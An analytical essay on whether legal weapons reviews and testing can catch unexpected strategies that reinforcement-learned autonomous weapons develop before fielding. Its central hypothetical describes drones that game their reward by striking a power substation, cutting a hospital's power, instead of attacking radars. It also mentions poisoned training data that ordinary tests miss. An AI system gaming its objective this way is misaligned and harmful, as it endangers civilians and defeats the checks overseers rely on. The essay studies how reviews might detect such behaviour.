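# Whether weapons reviews can detect unexpected engagement strategies before autonomous weapons are fielded

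## Weapons reviews, weapons tests and unexpected strategies

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition follows *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025 by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict. It covers weapons already in use, including mines, guns that shoot down incoming missiles at close range, and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until a target appears. A 2011 British doctrine note used a narrower definition, reserving the word "autonomous" for machines that understand their situation as well as a human does. Boulanin (2015) pointed out in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*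 that no weapon yet met that definition.

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons. One of its few peacetime duties requires states to check, before fielding a weapon, whether its use would be lawful. Lawyers call this check an Article 36 review, after the treaty article that imposes it, and rely on engineering trials for the facts. Machine learning makes the check harder, because a weapon that has learned by trial and error how to reach a goal may reach it in a way its designers never intended. Some people think reviews and trials can detect such strategies before the weapon is fielded. Others think complex weapons cannot be reviewed reliably, and those who take a middle position would approve a weapon only for the conditions in which it has been tested.

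### What Article 36 requires and whom it binds

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions, requires states parties to assess the legality of new weapons. A state party that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether its "employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or "by any other rule of international law applicable" to that state. Lawand (2006), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, written for the ICRC, writes that the article aims to keep out weapons whose use would always break the law and to restrict those whose use would break it in some situations.

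Many states that conduct weapons reviews define a "weapon" as the whole weapon system, including the sensors and software it needs to strike. "Means" of warfare are equipment that adds directly to a force's offensive capability but is not itself a weapon, such as surveillance software that helps forces choose targets. A "method" is the general way in which forces use weapons or means. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, counts attacks by swarms of AI-enabled drones as a method that needs review in its own right, while the particular tactics of soldiers on the ground fall outside the term. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems.

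As a treaty rule, Article 36 binds the Protocol's parties. Jevglevskaja's *International Law and Weapons Review* counted 174 parties and 22 non-parties, which include the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey. The United States has reviewed its weapons since 1974, three years before the Protocol, but it does so as Department of Defense policy. It said in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Customary law is the body of rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as obligatory. Israel also reviews weapons. In 2016 it called reviews the best instrument for keeping to lawful means of warfare, but it did not call them a duty.

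Those two positions matter because there is otherwise a respectable case for a customary duty. Most states have ratified the Protocol, and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 contained a forerunner of the review clause. But Buchan observes that most parties seem not to carry out the reviews they promised, and that the practice of non-parties, which carries special weight in such arguments, counts against a customary duty. A general duty could also rest on the Geneva Conventions, which oblige every state "to respect and to ensure respect" for IHL. The ICRC derives a duty of review from that obligation. Buchan accepts the derivation but finds the resulting duty narrower than Article 36. It would require a review before a weapon enters service, rather than from the first study onwards, and would cover only IHL, rather than all the international law that binds the state.

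It is uncertain how many states review new weapons at all. The ICRC could confirm nine in 2006, and Boulanin put the number at 12 to 15 in 2015. The UK government (2016) reported that fourteen states took part in a forum on reviews in 2015. A July 2019 article by Patrick Griffiths put the number known to conduct reviews at fewer than 20, a figure Buchan still relied on in 2026. Jevglevskaja, writing after the 2019 estimate, found at least twenty, but her count includes several states, Russia among them, on the basis of their own assurances that they comply. Governments keep most reviews secret, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough they are. Most of the world's armed forces are not known to conduct reviews, so the question of what a review can detect hardly arises for them.

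### The legal test

Boulanin breaks the assessment into steps that run from particular rules to general ones. The reviewer first asks whether a treaty or customary rule already bans or restricts this kind of weapon, as with blinding lasers and chemical weapons. If none does, the reviewer turns to the general prohibitions on weapons that cause superfluous injury, weapons that by their nature strike soldiers and civilians without distinction, and weapons likely to do widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage. If no rule fits, the reviewer can still consider the Martens Clause, an old treaty formula that appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, though its legal force is disputed.

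A soldier firing a rifle decides whether the target is lawful, but when a weapon selects its own targets, compliance depends largely on how the weapon works. The reviewer of an autonomous weapon must therefore also ask whether forces can use it within the rules on attacks. Distinction requires attackers to direct their fire only at military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to avoid or reduce that harm.

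The phrase "in some or all circumstances" allows a reviewer to approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan gives the example of incendiary weapons. The rule against unnecessary suffering protects people, not vehicles, so a reviewer could approve an autonomous incendiary weapon on the condition that commanders never use it against personnel. Such conditions become part of the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when and how they may use force.

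The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, though not the article itself, limits the review to a weapon's "normal or expected use". Under the commentary, a state need not foresee every misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon. For autonomous weapons, the ICRC infers that the reviewer must be able to anticipate how the system will operate, and that the system must therefore be understandable, predictable and explainable. The commentary seems to be about a person who uses a lawful weapon unlawfully. If a crew follows the manual and the weapon attacks in a way that its training produced and nobody foresaw, "misuse" is the wrong word, and "expected use" fits badly too. Sceptics about reviews focus on such cases.

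### How test results reach the reviewer

In test and evaluation, engineers measure what a weapon does in simulation and in the field, while legal reviewers judge whether using it would be lawful. Article 36 does not require reviewers to assess a weapon's efficiency, and they need not be technologists. But Buchan argues that they must know enough to understand how the weapon's makers trained it and what the test results and computer models mean.

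Boulanin described in 2015 how evidence for a weapons review is gathered and assessed, drawing on a seminar with officials from six states that conduct reviews. The manufacturer supplies documents on the weapon's characteristics and performance, and the armed forces add a concept of use, setting out how they intend to use it. Testers examine the hardware, chiefly the sensors, separately from the software, then test the whole system. Because live trials are expensive, they can do part of the testing in a simulator, running the system through a series of scenarios, each specifying the terrain, weather, forces, civilians and enemy behaviour. The reports go to the lawyers, who consult technical and medical experts, ask for more evidence if they are not satisfied, and then approve the weapon, approve it with conditions or reject it.

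How closely lawyers were involved in the tests varied by country. American officials who conducted reviews were often at the test sites, and the armed services had to complete one review before formal development began and another before they awarded the production contract. In Britain, military lawyers wrote the advice, but the experts they consulted had to confirm its facts before anyone signed it, and the Ministry of Defence could run its own tests to check the manufacturer's. Sweden's review delegation, which handled two or three weapons a year, relied on papers from the agency that wanted the weapon, but could ask for more when results fell short of scientific standards or were hard to interpret.

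IHL sets no pass mark for weapons tests, so a trial in which a weapon recognizes lawful targets 80 per cent of the time does not by itself show whether the weapon is lawful. Boulanin holds that the acceptable rate depends, case by case, on the target, the weapon's effects and the surroundings. A rate that would be acceptable for a weapon used against warships on the open sea may be far too low in a town.

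The reviewer also learns only what someone earlier in the process chose to measure. Boulanin lists several things that tests can establish, including whether a system performs as intended in normal conditions, how likely its functions are to fail, whether an operator can override it, and whether the consequences of misuse, system failure or a cyber-attack are foreseeable. A weapon could pass each of these checks while doing what its makers asked in a way they did not imagine, unless "as intended" covers the method as well as the outcome.

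### Training on a reward

Most of the weapons the ICRC describes as already in service strike whatever matches a fixed target profile, such as a radar signature or the shape of a vehicle. The designers chose the profile, and a reviewer can read it. This changes when a weapon learns its behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.

Engineers build a simulator and write a reward function, a formula that attaches a number to what happens in it. They also set up a policy, the rule that turns what the system senses into actions. In current practice the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, written θ. At first its actions are close to random. The simulator plays an episode, say one attack from launch to finish: the policy acts, the simulator works out the consequences, and the reward function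 scores each step. Training searches for the θ that makes the average total as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over many simulated episodes. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm adjusts θ slightly to make actions that led to higher totals than usual more likely. The cycle repeats, often over millions of episodes, until the score stops rising.

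In that procedure, the engineers define success and the search finds a way to achieve it, so nothing specifies a manner of attack. The engineers' intentions affect the result only through the reward function and the simulator. Anything they wanted but did not score, because it seemed too obvious to write down or because the simulator cannot represent it, has no influence. An emergent engagement strategy, a way of choosing or attacking targets that nobody specified or foresaw, appears when the simulator permits an unforeseen route to the reward, chance variation in the policy's actions finds that route, and it yields more reward than the one the designers had in mind. Engineers can add penalties for conduct they want to exclude, but only if someone has thought of that conduct first.

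An unexpected strategy can be lawful. These methods appeal to armed forces partly because they find tactics that human planners overlook, and many of those tactics will be harmless or even spare civilians. It is hard for reviewers to tell the lawful tactics from the unlawful ones.

### The drones and the substation

In a hypothetical case, a state trains a group of six drones to silence air-defence radars. The reward function gives 10 points for each radar that is off when the episode ends and deducts 2 for each drone lost, including those that destroy themselves in striking. It deducts 100 for a strike on a protected site, defined as a hospital, school or home. The simulated town has four radars that run on mains electricity, and the simulator turns a radar off if its power supply fails.

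The designers expect the drones to attack the radars. A policy that does so disables three of the four on average and uses up four drones, for a score of 30 − 8 = 22. At some point in training, a drone happens to hit a power substation. All four radars lose power, and the episode scores 40 − 2 = 38. The algorithm makes that choice a little more likely, the drones earn the higher score again, and by the end of training they attack the substation whenever it is within reach. The substation also supplies a hospital. The simulator does not model the hospital's electricity, and the penalty of 100 never applies because no drone touches the building.

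Here the drones correctly recognize the substation, so a test that compares their labels with the truth would show no errors. This differs from misidentification, in which a drone might mistake a school bus for a military transport. That is an error of perception, and an enemy can provoke such errors by altering how things look.

The substation case also involves no malfunction. Boulanin's example of a malfunction is a loitering munition that crashes in a populated area after its flight control fails. Reliability trials are meant to count such failures, and they would record none in the substation case.

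In situ learning, which continues after a weapon enters service, is a different problem from a strategy learned before review, although similar terms are used for both. Buchan uses "emergent behaviour" for what a system learns while in service, and the ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again when learning changes how it selects or engages targets. The drones finished learning before the review began, so their strategy is part of a fixed policy and testers have a chance to provoke it before approval. If they miss it, no later change in the software will prompt another review.

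Whether the strike is unlawful is debatable. A civilian object can become a military objective through its use, and a substation that powers air-defence radars may well qualify. The ICRC warns that such judgements depend on contextual cues that generalized target profiles capture poorly. It also accepts that when loitering weapons attack radars as part of a larger assault on an air-defence system, the attacker may assess the advantage of each strike in light of the whole assault, which could make the advantage of blacking out four radars large. The strike's legality depends on weighing that advantage against the indirect harm from damaging civilian infrastructure, here a hospital's loss of mains power, but the simulator did not compute that harm.

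The report of a single test run lists four of four radars silenced, one drone lost and no protected site struck. That is better than the average for the intended behaviour on the first two measures and equal to it on the third. An evaluator who replays the run sees a drone hit an installation that was powering enemy radars, and may reasonably judge it a clever shot. The evaluator cannot tell from that one strike that the drones have largely stopped looking for radars, or that they would do the same in the next town, where the substation supplies a hospital and the water pumps. To find that out, testers would have to log which object each drone chose over many runs in many scenarios, and trace who lost power afterwards. Tracing this requires a simulator that includes a civilian grid, and engineers decide what the simulator contains long before the legal review begins.

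## The case that reviews and testing can catch unexpected strategies

Supporters of weapons reviews can accept everything in the substation example and still expect a competent review to catch the drones' strategy. Because the trained policy is fixed, testers can run it as often as they like, and every run produces a record of where each drone went and what it hit. On this view, reviewers would miss the strategy only if nobody checked which targets the drones choose, and a good review procedure requires that check.

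Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders (2022), in *The utility of weapons reviews in addressing concerns raised by autonomous weapon systems*, treat reviews as a practical answer to many legal concerns about these weapons, provided that states adapt the reviews to autonomy. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, had written that reviews, if "done properly", are "a critical mechanism to prevent the use of inherently unlawful AWS" (autonomous weapon systems). They added that such reviews can restrict weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law predictably and reliably in some circumstances. They also conceded that few states conduct reviews and that no standard method exists. Their case is therefore about what a careful review could find, which may be much more than the average review finds today.

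### Reviewing each function that replaces a human judgement

Copeland, a colonel and lawyer in the Australian Defence Force, set out his method in a post for the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024) and in a book, *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Under this method, reviewers list the functions the system performs by itself, pick out those IHL would govern if a person performed them, and judge each against the rules that would bind that person.

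For the six drones, the list might include staying level, navigating, detecting radar signals, deciding what counts as a target, choosing between targets, timing the strike and calling it off. Of these, IHL regulates the choice between targets but not staying level. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, when several military objectives offer a similar advantage, an attacker must choose the one whose attack would endanger civilians least. A human planner looking at four radars and a substation would have to make that comparison. The drones choose without making it, so the reviewer has to find out which they choose when both a radar and the substation are within reach.

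That question leads a reviewer to the substation even if they have never thought about electricity, which is the best argument for the approach. Nobody can list in advance every strategy that training might produce, but military lawyers already know the fairly short list of judgements that IHL requires of an attacker. A reviewer can work through that list without having to guess what the machine has learned.

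In a 2012 article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, engineer Alan Backstrom and military lawyer Ian Henderson argued that developers need to know the rules of international humanitarian law on using weapons, and that lawyers need to know how forces will use the weapon in practice. They added that both groups must work with operators to write operating guidelines that account for the weapon's technical limitations.

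In the radar case, such cooperation would have testers log the facts about each strike that the legal rules depend on. For distinction, they would record whether each object was a military objective when a drone struck it. For the choice between targets, they would also record the objectives that the drones could have attacked but did not. For proportionality, the log would need an estimate of civilian harm from each strike. A lawyer could not assess compliance with any of these rules from the percentage of radars silenced alone.

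### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States has turned much of this into a procedure. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to manage the process. Advocates told the outlet that the revision made a vague review process workable for officials, although it imposed no major new limits on development.

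The directive requires verification, which checks whether hardware and software match their specification, and validation, which checks whether the system does the job its users need. Realistic tests follow. In developmental tests, engineers look for faults in the design, and in operational tests, troops use the weapon under conditions close to combat. Together the tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will function as anticipated against an enemy who adapts, and that it will complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot complete the engagement within those limits, it must break off or ask the operator.

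The directive requires tests to include an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, which is directly relevant to learned strategies. It does not specify how to conduct that analysis or how much is enough. Testers must also repeat their work after changes to the system, including changes from machine learning.

Most weapons that would attack without an operator's supervision also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the reviewers include the under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A working group with members from the department's legal, testing and AI offices advises them. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if it is substantially modified.

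Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the procedure does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. The procedure also exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that these weapons may engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, and that some weapons capable of full autonomy count as semi-autonomous because of doctrine and policy alone. The makers of the radar drones might sincerely put them in this class because an operator selects the four radars before launch, yet the drones would be selecting a substation that no operator had chosen. Whether the drones need the senior review would thus depend on behaviour that nobody had yet discovered.

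The 2023 directive appears to be still in force, although its replacement is overdue. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new text seems to have been made public by the start of December. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June to ask how the department would reduce the risks of a revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation" (Gallego 2026). Congress may also intervene. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate bill and a sparer House version, and it is uncertain whether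 either will become law.

### Australian and British practice

Australia has done the most to open the review method to discussion. In April 2024 its defence force's Directorate of Operations and International Law held a meeting in Sydney where government and independent experts from eight states, including New Zealand and Norway, discussed how to review autonomous weapons. Copeland chaired the meeting, and *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) summarizes it. A first meeting had taken place in Sydney in March 2023. In 2019 Australia told the United Nations talks that it treats testing and review as one layer in a system of control that begins with law and design and continues through training, certification and orders for use.

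British military lawyers review a weapon at the main milestones of its procurement. This timing matters for learned behaviour. If a lawyer asks before training what the drones may attack, engineers can change the reward or forbid certain targets for little money. If the lawyer asks only after the last trial, engineers may have to train and test the drones again, when the programme's managers have a delivery date to meet and strong reasons to accept the answer as good enough.

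Neither country publishes its reviews of particular weapons in a form that would show how reviewers handle a learned policy. The evidence from both therefore concerns how they organize reviews, and how often those reviews catch unexpected strategies remains unknown.

### Where the substation strategy could come to light

A programme that combined Copeland's approach with the American procedure would give several people a chance to notice what the drones had learned.

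| Stage | Who could notice | Record | Sign of the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Lawyer and design engineers | List of functions, reward function, permitted actions | Nothing stops a drone from attacking an object other than a radar |
| Training | Machine-learning engineers | Scores for each episode | Scores higher than attacks on radars could earn |
| Developmental tests | Test engineers | Log of objects struck and objects within reach | Drones attack the substation whenever they can reach it |
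| Operational tests | Troops and independent evaluators | Impact points and video | Radars go dark although no drone has hit them |
| Legal review | Reviewing lawyer and technical advisers | Test reports and concept of use | Choice of target made without weighing civilian harm |
| Senior review | Officials and their working group | Summary of tests and legal advice | No analysis of emergent behaviour, or one that leaves strikes unexplained |

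The easiest way to catch an unexpected strategy is to check the training scores. At least one drone is lost for each radar destroyed, if no drone can destroy two, so a perfect attack on all four radars scores 40 − 8 = 32. The substation strategy scores 38. Any episode that scores above 32 proves that the drones earned reward some other way, and an engineer who calculates this maximum in advance can set an alarm for higher scores. This works only if the reward is simple enough for someone to calculate the maximum, and it would miss an improper strategy that scored 30.

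Developmental testers have better evidence but can misread it. Suppose they run 200 episodes and the drones can reach a substation in half of them. In each of those 100 runs, one drone hits the substation and the rest hold back, for a total of 100 strikes. In each of the other 100 runs, four drones strike radars, for a total of 400. Substations account for 20 per cent of all 500 strikes, which an evaluator might take for an occasional behaviour. But the drones struck the substation in 100 per cent of the runs in which they could reach it. Testers can calculate that figure only if the log includes the objects that the drones could have attacked, which is the reason to involve a lawyer when engineers design the log.

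Live trials could easily give false reassurance. If the test range has no substation, or its radars run on generators, the drones will attack the radars as their designers expected. Troops and evaluators would accurately report the intended behaviour.

The reviewing lawyer comes late in the process but can still send the weapon back. If the lawyer learned that the drones tend to target substations, they could advise against approval, or advise approval only if engineers restrict the drones to radar sites. Monitoring and new reviews after fielding would provide another chance to catch such a strategy.

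The checks are far from independent, so their chances of missing the strategy can't simply be multiplied together. If five independent checks each had an even chance of catching it, the probability that all five would miss it would be 1 in 32. But the lawyer reads the test engineers' report, the senior officials read a summary of both, and all of them depend on the same simulator and the same log. If the log records only radars silenced, drones lost and protected sites struck, the later reviewers will lack the same information, and five checks may be little better than one.

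The substation is an easy case because the drones attack an unexpected kind of object. Suppose instead that enemy crews hold their fire when civilian traffic passes a radar, and that the drones learn to wait for a convoy because they lose fewer drones that way. Each drone still strikes a radar, so a tally of objects struck would show no errors, and a reviewer who examined target recognition separately from the timing of strikes might approve both. The functional approach can handle this if the reviewer treats timing as a judgement that affects civilians and asks for data on who was nearby at each impact. But the strategy is unlawful because of how several functions combine, and a checklist of functions makes such combinations harder to see. Sampling is another difficulty, because testers can observe only the strategies that their scenarios provoke.

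### Whether enough people are left to look

This case assumes enough skilled staff with enough time. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to get a view of weapons tests that was independent of the services buying the weapons. The services' own agencies run the trials, while the office approves test plans for the major programmes under its oversight and reports on the results. Directive 3000.09 also gives the office a role in setting test standards for autonomous weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support.

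In his memo, Hegseth justified the cut by saying that the office did redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon put the savings at more than $300 million a year. Defenders can fairly add that the office kept its legal duties and that the services still test what they buy. Many cheap drones would probably never have come under its oversight anyway. But an office of 46 people has less capacity to question a service's test plan, and reviewers would find the warning signs in the radar case mostly by asking such questions. The shortage of reviewers might not cause a visible failure, because tests and reports would stay on schedule while fewer people asked why four radars had gone dark after one impact.

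KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives newer figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The GAO surveyed ten officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six reported that their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The division that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. Ten officials are a small sample, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The survey still gives reason to doubt that every programme has someone available to ask Copeland's questions.

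The reformers answer that field trials with real units reveal more than paperwork does. Hegseth launched Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. Under the project, the Pentagon will use results from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to buy in quantity. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter covered by MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". Soldiers who use a drone week after week could notice behaviour that laboratory tests miss. But a competition that rewards silenced radars would favour the substation strategy for the same reason that training did, unless the judges also score how each side won.

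Testers may also lack independence. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one organization, Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare, is expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment. Testers who belong to the unit that wants the weapon may know it better than outsiders, but they have less reason to spend weeks investigating a successful test.

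The time allowed for legal work is shrinking too, at least for one class of weapon. In autumn 2026 the Pentagon issued a memo on weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as an attempt to reform slow approvals. The Pentagon's release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, sets a general limit of 10 days for legal reviews, starting when reviewers have the necessary information. The memo covers defensive weapons, many of which behave very differently from the radar drones. If reviewers can refuse to start the 10 days until they have a full log of strikes, that may be enough time to read it. If they must accept whatever the programme office sends, the limit leaves little time to commission new tests.

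### Secrecy and proposals to share practice

A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the Directive 3000.09 process for any particular weapon. Because this applies to successes as well as failures, the public cannot know whether an American review has ever caught a learned strategy that the designers had missed. Advocates of reviews must therefore argue from the design of the procedure, though a record of results would be far more persuasive.

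Secrecy can hamper reviewers. Backstrom and Henderson noted that governments often classify and compartmentalize the details of a weapon's capability, so lawyers, engineers and operators have to work around limits on what each may see. In the radar case, the lawyer might be cleared to see the test report but not the reward function, which would remove the earliest chance in the table to catch the strategy.

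Human Rights Watch wants reviews under the directive to be transparent and waivers to be rare. The British campaign group Article 36 has reported on work with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic that draws lessons from other fields of regulation. The suggestions include reviews by experts from several disciplines, publication of some results or procedures, a new review when evidence of harm appears, and independent bodies to enforce compliance. Boulanin argues that cooperation also serves governments' own interests, because testing is expensive and states that exchange information can find cheaper ways to do it.

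States could share some information about reviews and testing with little risk to security. Which functions a reviewer should examine, what a good test log contains and how to calculate a reward's maximum reveal nothing about a particular weapon. The Sydney meetings covered this kind of information, and the American counter-drone memo goes further within one government by requiring the department's components to share completed reviews with each other. Findings are harder to share. A report that a certain drone tends to attack substations would help allied reviewers look for the same behavior in their own weapons, but it would also help an enemy decide which substations to defend, or where to place one next to a hospital.

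## The case that complex weapons cannot be reviewed reliably

Sceptics think that even diligent reviewers with ample staff, time and access to a complex weapon would often miss its learned strategies. Their technical argument concerns the limits on what tests can reveal about a learned policy. Their legal argument is that a review considers a weapon's expected use, and nobody expects an emergent strategy. Many sceptics conclude that states should not field weapons whose effects they cannot predict.

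### What tests can reveal about a learned policy

In March 2026, government experts met in Geneva to discuss a draft text on autonomous weapons that mentioned testing in "realistic simulations". In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to that meeting, Stop Killer Robots cautioned that such simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, and that nobody could reliably test more complex systems this way. The short statement offers no technical evidence, so the claim depends on reasons that others have given.

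A deterministic system always responds to the same input in the same way. An anti-vehicle mine, for example, might explode under any load above 150 kilograms. Testers who try it with 140 and 160 kilograms learn a great deal about what it will do under 20 kilograms or 2,000, because they already understand the mechanism and are confirming the rule it follows.

A neural network can also be deterministic in this strict sense. If engineers fix θ and make the policy always take its highest-scoring action, the radar drones will do the same thing whenever their sensors receive the same readings. But suppose the drones attack radars in every trial where the nearest substation is more than four kilometres away. Testers cannot deduce from this what the drones will do at three kilometres, because θ contains no readable rule about substations or distances. The drones might change targets at three kilometres,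 or at two, or only when rain weakens the radar signal.

Complexity makes weapons harder to review than randomness does. If a policy chooses partly by chance, testers can run one scenario many times and measure how often it takes each action. But they learn little from those runs about how the policy will act in other scenarios.

In March 2023, Charles Ovink of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that it was "not currently clear" that there were any proven effective methods for testing non-deterministic systems, meaning less predictable and more adaptable ones. He did not say that no such method exists. He gave three reasons for doubt. Two runs of the same test may produce different results, a weapon may behave differently outside the test environment, and later changes to its data or algorithms may change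 its behaviour. Developers of civilian AI can often test it in surroundings very like those where people will use it. Ovink asked what test environment could satisfy the committee that a weapon would behave in combat as it had in trials.

Lawyers who favour reviews accept much of this. Buchan puts opacity first among the difficulties that AI creates for reviewers, since developers cannot always explain why a neural network acts as it does. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, add that AI systems can be brittle, meaning that they perform worse in conditions their training data did not represent, and that an enemy can tamper with them. Altered examples in the training data, for instance, may cause a weapon to misclassify certain targets in ways that tests under normal conditions would not reveal. They conclude that established test methods do not transfer straightforwardly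 to many AI systems. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), they had written that foreseeing the consequences of using a system can be difficult "if not impossible" without an explanation of how it reaches its outputs.

Like the substation strategy, such a planted fault is present before testing begins, and ordinary tests may never trigger it. Learning after fielding would make review even less reliable. Boulanin told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that some people would consider a weapon that keeps changing its own parameters inherently unlawful. He had less objection to a weapon that adapts to weather or the presence of civilians, if its makers can predict how it will adapt.

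The people who know most about the weapon may also fail to warn the reviewer. Goussac and Liivoja note that private developers hold much of the necessary information and expertise, and may withhold it to protect trade secrets or avoid liability. Ovink pointed out that companies often divide work in ways that make it hard for any one engineer to follow the wider consequences of a decision. The engineer who chose to deduct 2 points for each lost drone might never have seen a map of the simulated town, and so might not realize that the penalty made a single strike on the substation more attractive than four strikes on radars.

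Opacity alone does not prove that a weapon is untestable. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which drew on a meeting with technical experts, distinguishes knowing the process by which a system works (narrow predictability) from knowing what outcome will result (broad predictability). A reviewer of the radar drones needs to know which objects they attack and who gets hurt, and a good log of strikes can show this even if no one understands θ. But a reviewer who knows only outcomes has no firm basis for predicting what will happen in new situations. The technical argument is therefore strongest for weapons that will face conditions very different from those in their tests, and much weaker for weapons used only in conditions the testers have examined closely.

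### Whether a review covers behaviour that nobody expected

The 1987 commentary limits a review to a weapon's normal or expected use, which supports an argument against relying on reviews. By definition, nobody expected an emergent strategy, so it falls outside the review. A reviewer could then do everything the law requires and still approve a weapon that will attack unlawfully. In the radar case, the concept of use describes an attack on four air-defence radars in a town. The reviewer finds that forces can lawfully make this attack and approves the drones without considering the substation.

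This argument confuses a weapon's use with its effects. In the commentary, "expected" describes what the forces do with the weapon. Sending the drones against radars in a town is their expected use, and the strike on the substation is an effect of that use. Goussac and Liivoja write that a meaningful review requires the reviewer to foresee a weapon's effects in its normal or expected use. By that standard, the review is incomplete if the reviewer approves the drones without knowing that they attack substations, even when every document is in order.

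Defenders of reviews can also point to the phrase "in some or all circumstances", which lets reviewers attach conditions to an approval. A town where the substation supplies a hospital may be one of those circumstances. A reviewer who learns what the drones do there cannot ignore that behavior just because nobody planned it.

But the phrase helps only a reviewer who already knows how the weapon behaves. Forces could use the drones in many circumstances, and a reviewer can examine only those that seem legally important. Any military lawyer would think to consider civilians living beside a radar, but would consider a substation four kilometres away only if they knew that the drones might attack it or had asked what else the drones could attack.

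Defenders of weapons reviews can also argue that an effect may be foreseeable even if nobody foresaw it. A modest set of properly logged tests would expose the drones' substation habit, so a review that approved the drones without such tests would be poor. But if no reasonable amount of testing would have exposed a strategy, the sceptics are right that a careful reviewer could approve the weapon in good faith. How often that would happen depends on what tests can find, which a closer reading of Article 36 will not show.

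The legal argument is stronger when reviewers know that they cannot predict what the weapon will do. Article 36 does not specify what follows if a state cannot tell whether using a weapon would be unlawful. On a strict reading, such a state has not met its duty and should not adopt the weapon. A more permissive reading would let the state decide on the evidence it has and leave commanders to deal with the remaining doubt. Ovink urged the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee to consider what it would mean for a weapon's development if nobody could satisfactorily assess its compliance.

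A reviewer has little basis for choosing between these readings. Goussac and Liivoja stress that a review applies existing law and cannot create new standards, such as how much human involvement the law should require. A review cannot set a standard for predictability either. If states have never agreed how predictable a weapon must be, one country's reviewer may reject the radar drones while another approves them on the same evidence.

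### The case for prohibiting unpredictable weapons

The ICRC argues that unpredictability is a legal defect in itself. Customary law bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which include those that a user cannot direct at a specific military objective and those whose effects a user cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC reasons that if people cannot understand, predict or explain what an autonomous weapon will do, they cannot direct it at a specific objective, and using it is "tantamount to blind firing". It applies this argument to systems that are opaque to the reviewer, the commander, or both.

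It also considers complex swarms, which may show emergent behaviours. Nobody could be certain how such a swarm would perform, so predictions would have to rely on probabilities calculated for the conditions its makers anticipated. The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably foresee the effects of such a weapon, and concludes that weapons of this kind based on machine learning would likely be indiscriminate by nature.

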